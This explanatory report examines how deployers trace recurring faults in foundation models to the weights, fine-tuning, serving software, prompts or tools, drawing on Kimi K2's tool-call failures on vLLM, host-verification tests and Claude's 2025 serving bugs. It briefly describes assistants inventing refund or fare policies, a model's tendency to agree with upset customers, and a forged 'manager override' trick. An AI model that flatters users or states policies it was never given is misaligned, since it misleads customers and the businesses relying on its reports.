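# Can deployers find and report behavioural defects in foundation models?

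## Behavioural defects and the layers where they can start

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other companies adapt or build on, and those companies call it the base model. An online shop with a support assistant on its website, for example, has often rented or downloaded the language model underneath. When the assistant keeps giving the same kind of wrong answer, the cause may be in the base model, where its developer would have to repair it, or in something another company added before the product reached the customer. The shop is likely to notice the fault first. Whether anyone repairs it depends on whether the shop can trace its source, a task known as attribution, and whether the shop's report reaches a company that can act on it.

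### From developer to user

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and call the receiving organisation downstream. Starting from 36 model providers and some 13,000 public documents, they mapped about 9,700 organisations and found a network more than a line. OpenAI, for instance, does research, sells access to its models and runs its own chatbot. A line with five positions is still good enough for following a single fault.

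The developer trains the base model and can change its weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output. It has little control over what its customers build around the model. The host runs the model on its servers and sells access, so it controls the machines and the serving software, which turns a request into model input, runs the model and reads its output. The developer and host are often the same company, but when a developer publishes its weights, any company with enough hardware can act as host.

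A fine-tuner trains the base model further on its own data. In the commercial arrangement that *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes, the upstream provider supplies the model and the computing, and the downstream firm supplies its data and its knowledge of the field. Such a fine-tuner can know every example it added without ever handling the weights. The deployer offers the finished product to users and contributes the integration, which includes instructions, tools, retrieved documents, filters and code. Users control little beyond their own messages and settings. They know best what they want from the product, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, but may not know about failures that someone further up the chain has already identified.

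Neumann and Singh's paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, uses a customer-service chatbot to show how little of a system each company may see. One company provides the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and specific knowledge. Each "can generally only see (and control) that which they directly manage". Similarly, customers of a content-moderation service see a single component, while its owner sees a model, several filters and a queue for human review. Published weights give only partial visibility, because a deployer can inspect the model but still not see the software that a host has added around it.

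### What counts as a defect

A behavioural defect is a recurring tendency to produce wrong, harmful or unwanted output. The nearest established term is "flaw", which *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. A behavioural defect is narrower than a flaw because it requires repetition. *FLARE-AI* uses "incident" only for a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. One false refund promise by an assistant is an incident, and it is evidence of a defect if the assistant would make the promise again under similar conditions.

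When a defect is defined by the deployer's policy, the model's developer has trouble judging it. A refund promise is wrong only if it breaks the shop's rules, which the developer has probably never seen. The developer can answer for more general behaviour, namely whether the model follows the rules it receives and whether it says so when the deployer has given it none.

An outage is not a behavioural defect, because a server that times out has produced no behaviour to judge. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, inspects the conversations of its customer-service assistant. When the cause of a problem turns out to be a timeout or a failed write, the case goes to operations staff and is not evidence of the model's quality.

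Misuse is harder to separate from defects. A customer who pastes in a forged "manager override" to get a refund is misusing the assistant, but if any clumsy trick like this works, the assistant is too easy to misuse, which is also a defect. Longpre and colleagues accordingly count flaws whether or not malicious intent is involved.

In a disappointed expectation, the product did what its owner wanted and the customer disliked it. This can easily be mistaken for a defect, as one of Keeta's cases shows. In August 2026 a customer in Saudi Arabia asked about the refund for an order cancelled because the courier was late. The assistant never gave a refund status, and it displayed a card for an order from a different merchant. It was following Keeta's instructions, which allowed only a request to pick an order because the customer had not yet selected one and the lookup tool had returned none. The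 card was the order picker's opening suggestion. Jiang and colleagues report that the case needed a second review before the inspection closed it as expected behaviour.

### One refund promise and six places it could start

In a hypothetical failure, a customer tells a shop's support assistant that her boots have split after seven weeks. The shop gives no refunds after thirty days, but the assistant apologises and promises her a full refund.

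A similar error led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A passenger relied on the airline's chatbot, which presented the reduced bereavement fare as available within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travel. Air Canada's own webpage ruled out requests after travel. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its site, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. Businesses still bear the cost of chatbots that invent plausible policies, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). But assigning liability does not identify what needs repair. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the case did not establish where the wrong answer came from, or even whether a language model was involved.

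In the boots example, the promise could start in the base weights. The model's training text included many shops' return policies, and it may supply a typical one where this shop's rules are missing or vague. It may also tend to agree with upset people. Either tendency would probably appear in other companies' products too, which is why a base-model defect is worth reporting to the model's developer.

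The defect could start in the fine-tuning data. Suppose the shop trained the model on old conversations with human staff, who were allowed to grant refunds out of goodwill. The model would learn to offer these refunds without having the authority to grant them. Keeta's engineers faced a similar risk early on, when they inserted replies from human staff into the training conversations to improve the assistant's tone. Jiang and colleagues explain that this risked adding steps the assistant had never taken and facts only a human operator could know. The engineers later only reworded existing replies.

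The serving software is easier to overlook. It applies the chat template, which converts a conversation into the text format the model was trained to read. A mistake in the template, or a limit that silently cuts off long conversations, can remove the thirty-day rule before the text reaches the model. The shop's records would still show the correct instruction, so the model would appear not to have followed it.

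The shop writes the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's messages. An instruction such as "Make sure every customer leaves satisfied" can conflict with a strict refund rule, and the shop may never have decided which takes priority. The shop also supplies the documents the assistant searches. If they still include last winter's extended holiday returns policy, the assistant's promise is an accurate summary of an outdated page.

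Finally, a tool may have returned the wrong facts. In a second Keeta case, a customer complained about a charge for an order from one merchant, and the lookup tool returned a delivered order from another. The customer corrected the assistant, which acknowledged the correction but then showed a card for the same wrong order. Reviewers were highly confident that this was a defect, but it was less clear where it began, because the tool had kept returning the wrong order and the assistant had kept using it.

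### Swapping one layer at a time

The basic test for tracing a defect to a layer comes from ordinary fault-finding. The shop saves the failing request with everything that went into it and replays it repeatedly to see how often the false promise returns. It then replaces one layer, keeps the rest fixed, and replays the request again. If the false promise disappears, the replaced layer contributed to it.

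| Layer | A possible swap | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Run the same request on another model | The deployer, roughly |
| Fine-tuning data | Go back to the untuned model, or retrain without the suspect examples | The fine-tuner |
| Serving software | Run the same weights on another host | Anyone with access to a second host, if the weights are public; otherwise the host |
| System prompt | Reword or remove the suspect instruction | The deployer |
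| Retrieved documents | Put the correct policy in by hand | The deployer |
| Tools | Replace the tool's result with a correct one | The deployer |

The last column matters most. A deployer can swap the parts it built itself without changing anything else. If it rents a closed model, switching to a competitor's model changes both the weights and the serving software, so the deployer may rule out its own integration as the cause without learning whether to report the defect to the developer or the host. With published weights, it can test the two separately, as in the debugging of Kimi K2, an open model that misbehaved on servers run by companies other than its developer.

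Keeta uses a version of this test on live failures. Where feasible, its attribution stage replays the case while varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently. It labels a case "multi-cause" or "unknown" when it cannot isolate a single cause. These labels matter because Keeta retrains its model on failures that it attributes to the model. If it misclassified a broken tool as a model error, the retraining would teach the model to work around the tool. Keeta is the best-documented example of the method, but Jiang and colleagues do not report how often its attributions are right.

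A related idea appears in research on agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in many steps. *DeFA* (2026) looks for the step that caused a failure by considering whether a correct alternative was possible at that step and whether substituting it would have led to success. It uses a language model to assess this from the record instead of replaying the task. This takes fewer resources than a replay, but the result is a judgement about what would have happened rather than an observation.

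### Why language models make this harder

A programmer can usually reproduce a bug in an ordinary program by giving it the same input. This is harder with a language model, which draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same request to refund the boots may be approved one day and refused the next. Outputs can still vary in practice when the "temperature" is set to zero, although that setting should remove the randomness by making the model always take the most probable token.

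Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes differing outputs for identical requests to server load. A host processes requests in batches whose size varies with load, and batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round at each step, so the order can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Small differences like this can change which of two closely ranked tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may then change. According to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the lab sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model and got 80 different outputs, which agreed for the first 102 tokens and then diverged. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM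 Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can also alter responses significantly, especially in models that reason at length before answering.

Most of this variation is harmless for attribution if the shop scores the right thing. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that differences between repeated runs matter when they affect properties relevant to the process. Here the relevant property is whether the assistant promised a refund, however it phrased the apology. The shop then has to compare rates, which takes many runs. If the false promise appears in 2 of every 100 replays and a swap leaves the fault untouched, fifty replays will still all be clean with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. It takes roughly 150 replays to bring that probability below 5 per cent.

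The shop also has only partial control over whether everything else stays fixed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that a provider may put a new version behind an unchanged model name. The outputs then shift even though the shop has changed nothing. OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint" field to help customers track such changes. Without a similar field, a shop that runs its baseline in March and its swap in April may be comparing two versions of the model without knowing it.

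Interactions between layers make defects even harder to trace. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison in which some supply chains resemble a salad, from which one can pick out an ingredient, but AI supply chains often resemble a blended soup. Components amplify, dampen or cancel one another's effects. Suppose the promise appears only when the "leave satisfied" instruction and the outdated holiday page are both present. Removing either one stops the promise, so two separate swaps each seem to identify the cause. If instead the outdated page and a habit from fine-tuning are each enough to produce the promise, no single swap stops it, and the test appears to rule out both. Testing every combination would resolve this, but six layers with two versions each make 64 set-ups, and at 150 replays per set-up, one complaint would require 9,600 runs.

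A prompt can also hide a defect that lies elsewhere. If the shop adds "never discuss refunds", the false promises may stop, but the weights haven't changed, and the next deployer, whose prompt has no such line, still gets the promises. Conversely, a sufficiently leading instruction will produce a false promise from a model with no particular tendency to make one. So a fix in the prompt is weak evidence about the cause. Swapping the model under an old prompt also gives weak evidence. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that developers build applications around the quirks of a particular model, which makes the applications hard to move to another. A new model may fail under the old prompt only because the prompt was written for its predecessor.

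*HPFA* (2026) notes that early errors spread into later decisions and other components, so in products that take many steps, the visible failure can also appear far from its source. Keeta's convention is to look for the earliest defect. If that defect is in a tool, Keeta sends the case to tool repair even when the model erred later, reasoning that the later decisions relied on corrupted information. This is sensible when the aim is clean training data, but it explains the cause less well, since a better model might have noticed that the order was wrong, particularly after the customer had pointed it out.

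Keeta fine-tunes and serves its own model and writes its own instructions, so it is unusually well placed to trace a defect to the layer where it started. Even so, Jiang and colleagues could not attribute the assistant's improvement across versions to the model alone, because the surrounding software had changed at the same time. Tracing a defect is much harder for a deployer that rents everything except its prompt and documents.

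Car supply chains provide older evidence on the same problem. Several carmakers may buy the same part from one supplier, so a single fault can appear in many brands of car, and each carmaker has to work out whether the part or its own design is to blame. Recall records are dated, so they can be used to measure how long this takes.

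## Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimi K2 and publishes its weights, and at least a dozen other companies run the model and sell access. Few deployers could run it themselves. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites Moonshot's deployment guide, which puts the smallest set-up at 16 high-end graphics chips. Moonshot also sells access through its own service, so anyone who suspects a fault at another host can send the same requests to both and compare the results. One engineer did this, found that most of the expected output was missing, and traced the loss step by step.

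### 218 tool calls where Moonshot got about 1,290

A language model only produces text, so a product that has to look something up or change a record relies on tool calls. With each request, the deployer sends a list of tools that gives each one's name, purpose and accepted inputs. A sample request in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* offers two: `search`, which takes a list of queries, and `urls_fetch_tool`, which takes a list of web addresses. To use a tool, the model writes a structured passage containing the tool's name and the inputs. The serving software extracts this passage and passes it to the deployer's program, which runs the search and returns the results to the model. A call is valid if it names a tool on the list and its inputs fit the declared format, or schema. For example, a call to `search` that gives a single phrase instead of a list is invalid.

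The engineer's account, *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, appeared on the blog of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and sent it Moonshot's benchmark of 4,000 requests. The standard and faster versions of Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 and 1,301 valid tool calls, with no invalid ones. Kimi K2 on vLLM made 218 valid calls and 30 invalid ones.

The model had never attempted most of the missing tool calls. On vLLM, 3,705 replies ended as ordinary text, compared with fewer than 2,700 on Moonshot's service. A deployer would have seen a model that was bad at using tools and, without a second service for comparison, might reasonably have blamed the weights.

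### Tracing the gap

The engineer first tested the chat template, which formats the conversation for the model. vLLM normally applies the template itself, so the engineer applied it separately and sent the resulting text to a lower-level vLLM interface that doesn't apply one. The weights and the program running them stayed the same, but most of the failures disappeared. The fault was therefore in how vLLM used the template.

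vLLM was dropping a setting called `add_generation_prompt`, which makes the template end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the text stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. Moonshot's template function accepted this setting only through a catch-all for extra options. vLLM, as a security measure, passes on only the options that a function declares by name. Either choice is defensible, but in combination they removed the setting without producing an error message. Moonshot changed its published files to declare the setting, and the engineer submitted a change to vLLM that lets standard template settings through.

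The next group of failures came from conversations that included an earlier tool call with an empty message beside it. The engineer found stray brackets and labels in the prompts where the empty message should have been. vLLM converts a message into a list of pieces, so the empty message had become a list holding one empty piece of text. Moonshot's template was written for plain text and copied the whole list into the prompt. At the engineer's suggestion, Moonshot made this repair alone, changing the template to check whether a message is plain text or a list and handle either.

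Some calls still went missing after the model had written them. The engineer found these by reading the model's output before it went through vLLM's parser, the code that extracts tool calls. Moonshot's format gives each call an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, but the model sometimes wrote `search:2`. The parser looked for the tool's name after the full stop, so when there was no full stop, it failed and discarded the whole call.

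The model was probably imitating its input, since some test conversations contained earlier calls with the short identifiers. Moonshot's service renames these before the conversation reaches the model, so its own customers never had the problem. According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the service had itself generated the short identifiers. Moonshot advised hosts and users to rename them too, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser to the vLLM project. Correcting the two prompt errors had already made the short identifiers less common.

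None of these faults was in the weights, yet the developer made the main repair in two of the three cases. Moonshot writes the chat template and publishes it with the weights, while the host's software runs it. A report to the developer can therefore be useful even when the base model is working properly. But the repair only helps hosts that download the new files, and Moonshot names outdated versions as one reason some hosts fall short. The missing marker caused most of the failures, but the post does not give separate results for each repair, so it is unclear how much each of the other faults mattered.

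### The fault that Moonshot's service hid

After the repairs, the engineer reran the benchmark, and about a quarter of the calls were still invalid. Ordinary monitoring would not have revealed this, because 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed normally. The post's table gives 1,007 valid and 318 invalid calls, while its text gives 971 and 316, but the proportion is about a quarter either way. The table matches Moonshot's published results for vLLM, and the text may describe a different run.

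Some of the invalid calls were to tools the request had not offered. For example, the model would call `img_gen`, an image generator that appeared earlier in the conversation but was not on the current list. A shop's assistant might similarly try to issue a refund with a tool the shop had withdrawn. vLLM's post describes this as a known hallucination of the model, and no fault in the template or parser accounts for it. The post does not say how many of the 318 errors were of this kind. Others may have had missing or misplaced inputs, which Moonshot also warns about.

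Moonshot's service runs the same model but recorded no invalid calls, because it includes a component called the Enforcer. The Enforcer uses constrained decoding, which limits the tokens the model can choose from. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), which describes an open-source program for the same purpose, explains that invalid tokens receive a probability of zero. Suppose a request offers only `search` and `urls_fetch_tool`. Once the model has begun a tool call, it has to continue with one of those two names, even if it would otherwise have written `img_gen` nine times out of ten.

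The tendency is still in the weights, but Moonshot's customers do not see it. Customers of a host without a similar component do see it, and they have good reason to blame the host because the official service works. In this case, comparing the host's service with the developer's misleads customers about which company is responsible.

Constrained decoding can also hide a model's bad decisions. MLC recommends its program for enforcing format, not for changing the meaning of a response. If constrained decoding forces a model to call `search` when it would have called an image generator, the call is valid but may be useless, and a benchmark that counts valid calls still records it as a success. Moonshot's perfect score therefore reflects the combined performance of the model and the Enforcer.

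The restriction can also introduce a new fault, which a proposed fix for vLLM addresses. When a request required Kimi K2 or K2.6 to call a tool, vLLM could force the model to use a generic format instead of Kimi's own, and the parser might then fail to recognise the call.

Hosts were better placed when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced support on the day the weights became public. A Python program now builds the model's input directly, replacing the older kind of template, and vLLM can constrain tool calls during decoding. Some behaviour still depends on settings. In vLLM's *kimi k3 tool parser*, a request that forces one particular tool returns an error unless strict tool calling is switched on, though an error is at least easier to notice than a setting that silently disappears.

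### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot created the benchmark that the engineer used, the K2 Vendor Verifier, after receiving many complaints about the accuracy of K2's tool calls and seeing large differences between hosts. The benchmark sends each host 4,000 requests, compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service, and produces two scores.

Trigger similarity measures whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's service. Suppose that out of 100 requests, Moonshot's service makes a call on 40 and a host makes one on 50, and that 30 requests appear in both groups. Precision is the share of the host's calls that match Moonshot's: 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made: 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

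F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays low when either precision or recall is low. A host that called a tool on all 100 requests would have perfect recall but only 40 per cent precision, and would score 57 per cent.

Moonshot's service does not score 100 per cent against its own reference answers either, because the model's output is partly random. In repeated runs it averaged 84 per cent for K2-0905 and 76 per cent for K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Moonshot set the pass marks a little lower, at 80 and 73 per cent. This is sensible, since a host cannot be expected to match the official service more closely than that service matches itself. After the repairs, K2-0905 on vLLM scored 83.57 per cent, so it was again calling tools at about the right times.

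The other score, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls that pass validation. For vLLM this was 1,007 out of 1,325, or 76 per cent. Moonshot's results for K2-0905 on 15 November 2025 include the following:

| Host or serving software | Trigger similarity | Calls made | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
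| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM | 80% or more | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% |
| SGLang | 80% or more | 1,269 | 928 | 73.13% |
| Baseten | 80% or more | 1,243 | 901 | 72.49% |
| Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 544 | 84.47% |

Groq's calls were all valid, but it too often made them on requests that didn't need one or left them out on requests that did. Nebius made only half as many calls as Moonshot's service. The results differ from host to host, which suggests that each host has a problem in its own set-up.

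The entries between 72 and 76 per cent, however, suggest that the shared weights have a tendency to produce invalid calls, which some hosts restrain and others do not. These entries include vLLM, a rival serving program called SGLang, and four companies (Baseten, Together, AtlasCloud and Volc). All six passed on trigger similarity but produced invalid calls at nearly the same rate, and six unrelated mistakes would be unlikely to have such similar effects. The evidence is not conclusive, because the companies may be running the same serving software and Moonshot does not say which of them restrict output.

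A host's result for one model is also a poor guide to its result for another. DeepInfra scored 100 per cent for K2-0905 and 86.91 per cent for K2 Thinking on the same day.

Moonshot competes with the hosts it ranks, so it benefits if their results look worse than its own. It has published the test program and half of the test set, so hosts can check their scores. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) also points to an independent evaluation by Andon Labs that found better tool calling on the official service.

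Moonshot released a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many reports of poor benchmark scores had turned out to involve wrong sampling settings, such as temperature. Further testing found that differences between the official service and other hosts were widespread. The new verifier has six checks, chosen to expose particular mistakes in running a model:

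- **Settings:** The host must enforce the required sampling settings before the other tests begin.
- **OCRBench:** This five-minute test of reading text in images shows whether the host's image processing basically works.
- **MMMU Pro:** A wider variety of images tests how the host prepares them for the model.
- **AIME 2025:** Competition mathematics problems require very long answers. These reveal errors in the host's store of intermediate results, and damage from quantization (storing weights less precisely to save memory), that short answers can hide.
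- **Tool calls:** The K2 test remains because an agent's early tool errors compound in later steps.
- **SWE-Bench:** The model works through complete programming tasks as an agent. Moonshot has not published this part because it depends on a separate test environment.

Moonshot's full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is a lot for a deployer investigating one odd complaint. To catch problems earlier, Moonshot lets hosts test models before release and works with the developers of vLLM and other serving programs on fixes. It has also promised a public leaderboard to give hosts a reason to care about accuracy.

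### Testing whether a host serves the stated model

A deployer may also suspect that the host is running a different model altogether. Researchers have developed statistical tests that check for this using only the text the host returns and a trusted reference.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten responses to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a host, and the same number from the published weights. They measured the similarity of two responses by counting the positions at which the text matched. If both sets come from the same model, a host response should resemble a reference response as much as two responses from the same set resemble each other. The test statistic is:

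average similarity within the host's set + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The test statistic should be close to zero when the models are the same. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, an auditor can shuffle the "host" and "reference" labels many times and recalculate the statistic. In simulations, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting changes such as quantization. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models, for under a dollar per audit. Perplexity's services failed every test, and one differed from the Llama weights about as much as GPT-3.5 did.

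Finding a statistical difference does not establish its cause or whether users are worse off. Wu and colleagues found that all six third-party services they tested for a DeepSeek model differed from the official one, but their method cannot identify which component had changed. The size of the difference also had little detectable relationship to accuracy on a set of difficult science questions. Tests can also miss real changes. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) outperformed the earlier test in most of the paper's comparisons, but none of the methods tried there reliably detected Gemma and Mistral models with weights rounded to 8 bits.

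These tests can falsely accuse a host that has only added a system prompt. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five models locally with added system prompts. The 2024 test wrongly reported a different model 67 per cent of the time, and the 2025 test did so 53 per cent of the time. Their alternative offers the model several equivalent tools, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo for sending an email, and records which it picks. An added prompt seldom changes this preference, and the new test wrongly reported a different model 7 per cent of the time.

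Changes of this sort are common. According to *Forty Questions* (Parikh 2026), *AgentProv* found that 44 per cent of 75 open-model services on the marketplace OpenRouter departed from the official chat template. The chat template was also the layer that failed for Kimi K2 on vLLM.

The test in *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for legitimate variation between hosts. A host's choice of temperature or default prompt tends to shift all its responses together, whereas secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model produces individual responses that the stated model would have been very unlikely to write. The test adjusts for the general shift and counts the remaining outliers. In 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, 200 requests gave it at least a 69 per cent chance of detecting a host that substituted a tenth of its responses. Its false-alarm rate was below 7 per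 cent for each of 26 honest services. The 2024 and 2025 tests, adjusted to tolerate the same variation, detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions they were tried on. When responses were long, however, the new test almost always missed an earlier release of the same Qwen model served from the developer's own platform, though it usually caught that release when another provider served it.

Parikh's own test uses prompts that call for one-word answers, such as "Name a sound". With forty answers, it picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5 per cent of trials. Of 96 open-model services on OpenRouter, 92 answered like the model they advertised. One service sold as Llama 4 Maverick was really running Gemma 4, which gave its own name when asked. A Kimi K2.5 service answered like the older K2, but its answers also matched those of K2.5 with reasoning turned off, so the cause was probably a setting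 rather than a substituted model.

Resellers of closed models have a worse record. *KBF* (2026) found that 7 of 28 reseller services were inconsistent with the models they claimed to offer, with premium Claude services the most affected. For a deployer using an open model from an established host, though, it makes more sense to check the template and settings before suspecting fraud.

### When the reference is wrong

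All these comparisons treat the reference as correct. If K2's weights made it promise refunds against a shop's rules, a host that ran the model faithfully would make the same false promises at the same rate and pass. Moonshot AI wants users to be able to distinguish "model capability defects" from "engineering implementation deviations", but comparing a host with Moonshot's service measures only the deviations. A pass is limited evidence even about those, because it applies only to the samples evaluated, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) cautions about the 2024 test.

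Trigger similarity shows the difficulty. In EvalScope's version of the verifier, the sample request has a label saying that the model should not call a tool, next to a record that Moonshot's service did not call one. The score measures agreement with that record, whether or not a search would have helped the user. The reference data also contain errors, and EvalScope has to clean up a few earlier tool calls with malformed inputs before it can use them.

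An official service also reflects choices that are not part of the weights. Mei and colleagues found that one model's developer applied a repetition penalty on its own service. When they did not count such penalties among the legitimate settings, their test flagged that service in 27 per cent of audits of short responses.

Schema accuracy revealed K2's calls to missing tools because it checks each call against the tools in the request and does not depend on Moonshot's answers. A deployer can write similar checks from its own rules, such as whether a promised refund falls within thirty days, and run them on several hosts. If the same failure appears on hosts with different serving software, the base model is the more likely source, even if the developer's service appears to work correctly. Running the published weights without added safeguards gives even better evidence, provided the template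 and parser work. The vLLM engineer had to fix both before the model's own fault became visible.

Deployers may soon be unable to compare other companies' K2 services with Moonshot's own. TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models* reports that Moonshot plans to withdraw the models from its API by the end of December 2026. Deployers will still have the weights and the stored answers, but they will not be able to check a new failing request against Moonshot's service. Customers of closed models can still query the official service but cannot run the weights without the safeguards around them.

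## Complaints about Claude and GPT-4o, models seen only from outside

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT-4o private, so a deployer that suspects a fault has no copy of its own to test and depends heavily on what the developer finds. On three occasions in 2025 and 2026, users complained that a model had become worse, and the developer later published the dates and causes. The complaints were hard to tell apart from outside, although one set was caused by serving software, another by an application built around the model, and the third by training.

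### Three serving bugs in Claude, August to September 2025

Some users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), three overlapping bugs in its serving systems caused the problem. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. It started investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

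The earliest bug dates from 5 August, when Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version that could handle conversations of up to a million tokens. At first only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made the problem much worse, and the share peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server as the first request. Some people therefore had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of those using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted during this period.

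On 25 August Anthropic also misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

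The remaining bug was in the way the serving software picks each token. The software keeps only the most probable tokens, enough to make up 99 per cent or more of the total probability, and draws one of them at random. To rank the tokens, Anthropic used a fast method that could be slightly wrong about the least probable ones. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished. Some steps in the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, without realising that it had been hiding another fault. For some batch sizes, the fast ranking was completely wrong. Batch size normally affects only the choice between two closely ranked tokens, but here it could eliminate the most probable one.

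This bug was very hard to catch by replaying a request. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the code from that model on 4 September. It withdrew the code from Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing that users' complaints about that model fitted the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code from that model too as a precaution.

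Customers' experience depended greatly on where they bought Claude. Amazon also sells access to it through Bedrock, and Google through Vertex AI. The corrupted text and the faulty ranking did not affect either service. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affected fewer than one request in 250,000 on Vertex AI. A Vertex AI customer could truthfully report no problems in the same week that a Claude Code user found the product badly degraded. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

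Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group. These tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes and did not immediately suspect the load balancing.

The blogger Willison (2025) points out in *Anthropic* that privacy rules made the investigation harder. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the failures they needed to reproduce. Deployers hold their own logs, so if their customers permit it, they can send the developer a complete failing request that its engineers might otherwise be unable to see.

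On 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began, Anthropic confirmed it in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It described the fix as already rolled out, but according to the postmortem, the fix reached all of Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI only on 16 September, and Bedrock on 18 September. Before then, a Bedrock customer who still saw an occasional bad answer could wrongly have ruled out the bug as the cause.

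### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Claude Code sends requests to the same API, or programming interface, that outside companies use. It adds its own settings, system prompt and handling of the conversation history, which makes Anthropic a deployer of its own model. In spring 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in these additions. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and Cowork, another Anthropic product, but the API worked normally throughout.

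On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort" setting, which governs how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the program explained the change, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and most never changed the setting back. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

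On 26 March Anthropic released a change to Claude Code meant to make old sessions cheaper and faster to resume. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model has a record of why it took each step. After an hour without activity, the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, a bug made it clear all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn, which left the model with hardly any record of its reasons. Users saw the model forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users separately complained that their usage limits were running out too fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

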